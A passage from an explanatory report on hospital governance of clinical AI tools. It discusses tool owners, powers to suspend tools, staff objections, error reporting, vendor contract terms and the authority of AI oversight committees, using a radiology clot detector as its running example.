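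Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, argues that healthcare needs accountable owners and oversight after approval because employees are now building their own applications. A nurse who builds a small program to summarise handover notes becomes its owner by default but may not realise it.

No study seems to have compared hospitals that name an owner for each AI tool with hospitals that don't. The case for naming one rests on the volunteer's dilemma and on faults, like the renamed protocol, that one attentive person could have caught.

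### The power to switch a tool off

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report through managers who aren't under pressure to launch, and to be able to call a halt that no one under that pressure can override. In a hospital, the person with this power could report to the medical director or the board's safety committee rather than to the head of the project that bought the tool.

It also makes sense for a system to be easier to stop than to restart. Any radiologist who sees the clot detector malfunctioning could pause it on one scanner straight away, but only the safety lead could switch it back on, after seeing evidence that the fault is fixed. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar rule for launches, in which a system moves to the next stage only when there is positive evidence that it's safe, because at NASA the people urging caution ended up having to prove that a flight was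 dangerous.

American hospitals that use radioactive materials already have a post with most of these powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to appoint a radiation safety officer and give this person enough authority, independence, time and resources to identify problems and stop unsafe work. The rule shows that hospitals can operate with such a post, but not how much harm the post prevents.

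Better evidence comes from infection control. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that had adopted five precautions for inserting catheters into large veins. Staff could stop a doctor who skipped one, except in an emergency. Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. The programme also included training, checklists and regular feedback, so the power to stop doctors may explain only part of the improvement. When English units tried a similar programme, infections were also falling in units that hadn't started it yet.

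NASA's experience shows the risk of relying on a new safety office. The agency set one up at its headquarters after the Challenger disaster. After the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, investigators found that safety staff still depended on the programmes they oversaw for much of their funding. A hospital could repeat this mistake by paying its AI safety lead from the digital transformation budget.

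The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, from the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, advises practices to decide who may take a tool offline. It also suggests specific rules for stopping a tool's use on children's scans if accuracy falls markedly, routing errors recur or override rates stay high. What appears to be an earlier ACR draft had no clause on who could take a tool offline.

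The people most independent of a project often know the least about it. Medical physicists may be a good compromise in radiology, because they understand scanners and already test equipment that other people want to use. The college suggests that they help set the criteria for reverting to an earlier version of a tool.

### Written objections and a pre-mortem

Barkett and colleagues propose that organisations record objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them up a separate line of management. This is meant to keep objections from getting lost, as the engineers' did the night before the Challenger launch.

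Suppose a radiologist writes that the clot detector is missing clots on the new scanner. The owner could have ten working days to reply with the checks done, the decision and a date to review it. If the radiologist isn't satisfied, the objection goes to the safety lead. Other radiologists can read the objection and the reply, so the night shift also learns of the problem.

Requiring a written reply has a weakness, because a hospital could answer every objection with "We have reviewed this and found no evidence of harm". NASA's waivers were signed documents too. It would help to require the owner to state what evidence would change the decision, such as "six missed clots on that scanner in a month", because somebody could then count the cases. No hospital appears to have tested this procedure for AI.

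The pre-mortem is a planning exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. Before a launch, the team imagines that the project has already failed badly, and each person writes down why. For the clot detector, a radiographer might write that someone renamed a protocol, and a radiologist might admit that after six months she'd probably stopped checking unflagged scans carefully. An IT manager might write that an update went live over a bank holiday. The team then decides which of these failures to guard against and who will do it.

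Barkett and colleagues recommend the pre-mortem because it forces people to spell out risks they would otherwise accept without discussion. It also gives junior staff permission to be pessimistic. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked university students to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily make a plan safer, and results from students may not apply to a hospital committee. But a pre-mortem takes about an hour, so it doesn't need to prevent much harm to be worthwhile.

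### What staff feel able to raise

A formal right to object is of little use to people who aren't sure whether they have a valid concern. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* draws on interviews with 165 staff at three hospitals in two countries between 2014 and 2016, and identifies four influences on whether people treated something they had noticed as a concern they could voice.

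One factor was how certain people were that something was wrong. A member of staff watched a doctor insert a chest drain while the patient seemed to be in excruciating pain, and suspected that the doctor was doing it wrong, but had never inserted one and said nothing. Interviewees also found it harder to report a pattern of small problems than a single clear incident.

Staff also generally found it easier to raise concerns about systems than about people. Problems with IT, test ordering or medication processes seemed factual and fixable, and nobody had to take the blame. Rudeness, bullying and poor technique were much harder to bring up.

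People also considered whether the behaviour was forgivable. One interviewee thought a trainee's incorrect procedure should probably have led to a safety report, but nobody filed one because the trainee was still learning. Finally, staff were unsure about raising things that everyone around them accepted. When one complained about a doctor's conduct, the nursing team leader said "that's just how he is" and wouldn't speak to the doctor.

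Concerns about a faulty AI tool can also have the features that kept people quiet, even though they seem easy to raise because they are about a system and put nobody's feelings at stake. The evidence is usually a pattern, such as flags becoming rarer, and a radiologist may feel unqualified to say that a model is wrong. Some concerns about AI are also complaints about a colleague's conduct, for example that a senior consultant seems to be skimming the unflagged scans.

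A hospital could make it easier for staff to raise concerns by telling them that a suspicion is enough and that the owner will check it. The researchers recommend that staff agree on what counts as a concern and have forums to discuss it, because a list of criteria won't be enough. They didn't test whether this works. Their interviewees were volunteers, so people who never speak up at work may be missing from the sample.

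### Learning meetings, error reports and workarounds

Many radiology departments already hold peer-learning meetings, where doctors discuss missed findings without scoring or punishing whoever missed them. The American College of Radiology wants practices to use such programmes to review complications that AI may have contributed to, and to record in a standard form when doctors accept, reject or override a tool's results. Doctors at the meeting can then discuss both why the radiologist missed a clot and whether the tool processed the scan.

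Fear of blame makes meetings about AI errors less informative. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that those with more open leaders recorded more drug errors, apparently because staff were more willing to admit them. A department that starts discussing AI errors should expect the number of reports to rise. If managers treat the rise as a sign of failure, staff will soon report fewer errors.

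According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026), ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates patient safety problems, recommends that hospitals investigate staff concerns about AI and foster a "just culture". In a just culture, managers don't punish honest mistakes but still act on recklessness. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* (2026) lists its ten main concerns for 2026, with AI in diagnosis first, unrecognised and unreported harm fifth, and a culture of blame eighth. ECRI also owns a company that trains hospitals in just culture, so it has a financial interest in recommending it.

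In 2026 ECRI extended its free, confidential reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which should encourage people to keep reporting. In a survey of 124 people, mostly quality and safety managers, ECRI found that 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output. This may be the most useful result, because most of the respondents are responsible for knowing about such errors.

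Aviation is the model for confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty if the breach was unintentional. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. Pilots have an unusually strong motive to report hazards because their own lives are also at risk.

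Error reports rarely capture workarounds, because someone whose shortcut succeeds doesn't think of it as an error. A hospital needs a separate, very short form where staff record what gets in the way, what they do instead and how often. The owner then removes the cause or makes the workaround official. There is some evidence that this second step works, since changes to software and policy reduced several workarounds at the hospitals in the American barcode study. It is less certain that staff would fill in the form, especially if an earlier admission led to a reprimand.

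### Patients' reports

Patients and families sometimes notice a decline before staff do, partly because they haven't got used to it. Wiig and colleagues describe how families at Morecambe Bay, the subject of an English inquiry into maternity care, were often told that theirs was an isolated case. The paper argues that hospitals should treat what patients say as safety data.

The main example is Martha's Rule, which gives patients' families and staff a way to get a rapid review from a critical care team and encourages staff to ask patients at least daily how they're doing. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family had repeatedly said they were worried about her. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier.

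For problems that develop more slowly, Wiig and colleagues suggest analysing many complaints together. Researchers in Ireland have used a standard method to find "hot spots" and "blind spots" of harm in complaints about hospitals. Others have used software to search stories on Care Opinion, a patient feedback website, and found safety incidents that formal channels may have missed.

None of this work concerned AI tools. Patients can't see a routing rule, but they can see some of the results. A patient who reads her notes may be the first to spot that an AI scribe has recorded the wrong drug. Someone whose clot was missed may complain after another hospital finds it. If the complaints office then checks whether an AI tool processed the first scan, the tool's owner can learn about a case that no internal audit would have found.

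Complaints will reveal problems slowly, because most patients with a missed clot will never find out that it was missed. Patients also can't suggest that AI played a part if they don't know the hospital uses it, which is a practical reason to tell them.

### Protected time

A tool's owner cannot do the job without time set aside for it. Suppose the owner of the clot detector spends 15 minutes a week comparing scan counts and an hour a month on disagreements and objections. A yearly audit of 460 scans adds about 77 hours, bringing the annual total to about 102 hours, or nearly 14 working days. Ten such tools would need about 136 days, more than half of a full-time post, although other readers could share the audits. Clinical safety officers in English trusts have fewer than three days a year for each system.

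The time also has to be protected in busy weeks. If the owner is a radiologist, unread scans will always look more urgent than a monitoring spreadsheet. The hospital could put monitoring sessions in the rota, as it does with teaching, and report cancelled sessions to the board. Nobody has shown that protected time for AI safety improves patients' outcomes, but it's hard to see how the other measures could work without it.

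### Contract terms that help a hospital object

Contracts often shift risk onto the hospital, but they can also give it information and the right to act. Four terms would be particularly useful for the clot detector:

- **Update notices.** The vendor tells the hospital before each new version and explains what has changed. The hospital can test it first.
- **Performance data.** The hospital can export the score, the software version and the processing record for every scan.
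- **Audit rights.** The hospital can see the vendor's test results and the faults that other customers have reported.
- **Suspension.** The hospital can switch the tool off without the vendor's agreement and without a penalty.

The American College of Radiology says vendors should warn customers before releasing a new version. It also encourages them to disclose why a tool rejected a scan and how performance has changed for particular groups of patients. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI want hospitals to discuss monitoring responsibilities during contract negotiations. The audit rights they suggest cover only how the vendor handles data, so a hospital that wants to check the tool's accuracy has to ask for that right too.

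The last term has a precedent in other industries. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation Part 2* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes "kill-switch" rights that let a business immediately suspend AI that acts on its behalf, even if the vendor disagrees. It also describes a duty on vendors to pause or retrain a model that produces harmful results, even when the service counts as available. This duty would suit clinical AI well, since a tool can miss clots while its server is running normally.

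Hospitals should also plan for the end of the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) has separate phases for monitoring, incident response and moving away from a product. If a patient sues three years after a hospital changed vendors, the hospital will need the old tool's records.

A large hospital group can probably negotiate all these terms, but a small hospital may have to sign the standard contract unless it buys jointly with others. There is no published evidence on whether hospitals with these terms find faults sooner.

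### Three sets of guidance

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear in the United States who has to set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. Professional bodies have partly filled the gap, with different priorities. For ECRI, this section uses its reporting network and its 14 recommendations in the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026).

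| | ECRI | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | American College of Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Clear roles for adoption, oversight and monitoring | Designated leaders; regular updates to the board | An impartial group including an imaging physician |
| Who can suspend a tool | Not specified | Not specified | Each practice should decide |
| Staff concerns | Encourage and investigate them | A process for telling leaders and vendors about errors | Users report new issues to the governance group |
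| Learning from errors | Training in how to report; a national reporting network | Voluntary, blinded reports to an outside body | Peer-learning reviews; logged overrides |
| Patients | Tell them, get consent and let them opt out | Tell them when appropriate; get consent where relevant | Be open with them |

ECRI pays the most attention to staff and patients. The Joint Commission and CHAI focus on management. They suggest using existing safety committees where possible, which saves effort but may add AI to an already full agenda. The radiologists' college is the most specific about stopping the use of an AI tool. None of the three gives safety staff a power of suspension that managers can't override, or sets aside a fixed amount of time for the work.

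All of this guidance is voluntary. Radiology Business' *'Insufficient governance of AI' is the No. 2 patient safety threat* (2025) describes an ECRI report from that year, which cited a survey in which only about 16% of hospital executives had a system-wide AI policy in 2023. In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, and CHAI published playbooks. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the certification assesses a hospital's governance and doesn't validate individual tools. The radiologists' college already runs a recognition programme for imaging sites, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the college's council may approve an accreditation programme in spring 2027.

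Certification could push hospitals to create the committees and inventories that many lack, but it could also reward good paperwork instead of good decisions. A slide deck from CHCANYS, New York's association of community health centres, presents the playbooks' worksheets and checklists as a benefit for small organisations, and they probably are. However, some English hospitals met their safety standards with templates they had barely edited.

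### Should a committee refuse tools or only advise?

It is hard to decide how much authority to give an AI committee, because departments may stop consulting one that can refuse a tool and may ignore one that can only advise.

In an invented example, a hospital's departments want, over several years, 20 tools that would be unsafe there, and its committee can spot 80% of the unsafe tools it sees. If the committee is advisory, it sees all 20 and warns about 16. Departments follow its advice only half the time, so 12 unsafe tools go into use, including the four it missed, and the hospital knows that all 12 are in use.

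A committee that can refuse tools sees fewer of them than an advisory committee does, because some departments bypass it. If departments bypass it for a quarter of the 20 unsafe tools, it reviews 15, refuses 12 and wrongly approves 3. With the 5 that bypassed it, 8 unsafe tools are in use, compared with 12 under the advisory committee, but nobody is monitoring those 5. If an unmonitored tool does twice as much harm as a monitored one, the 8 tools together do slightly more harm than the advisory committee's 12. On these assumptions, the power to refuse reduces harm only if departments bypass the committee for less than about 22% of tools.

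How easily staff can bypass the committee depends on the tool. A clot detector needs a connection to PACS, which IT can decline to set up without the committee's approval. A doctor can use a chatbot on her phone without anyone's help, and some British GPs use one despite a ban. AI features can also arrive in an update to software the hospital already owns, so a department can bypass the committee without meaning to.

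The power to refuse makes most sense for tools that need IT's help to connect to hospital systems, particularly those that affect diagnosis or treatment. For chatbots and scribes, a quick answer and an approved alternative will probably do more than a ban. If a committee takes six months to approve a scribe, the effect is the same as refusing it, and doctors will find their own.

The person who wants a tool shouldn't also decide whether to adopt it. What appears to be an earlier draft of the radiology guidance kept a tool's champion off the governance group. The later version allows a member to propose a tool but suggests that they withdraw from the decision. The later rule is more practical for a small department, where the only radiologist who understands AI may be the one asking for the tool. It is also weaker, because the colleagues who vote still have to work with that person.

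An advisory committee can avoid becoming a formality if ignoring its advice takes some effort. A department head who goes ahead against that advice could be required to sign a statement of the reasons, which the board would see. The statement would expire after six months, and renewing it would require new evidence from the tool's use, not just the absence of reported incidents.

A hospital can also check its committee's record of decisions. If one proposed tool in five is unsafe for local use, the chance that 20 in a row are all safe is about 1%, so a committee that has approved 20 tools without refusing, delaying or changing any has probably missed an unsafe one.
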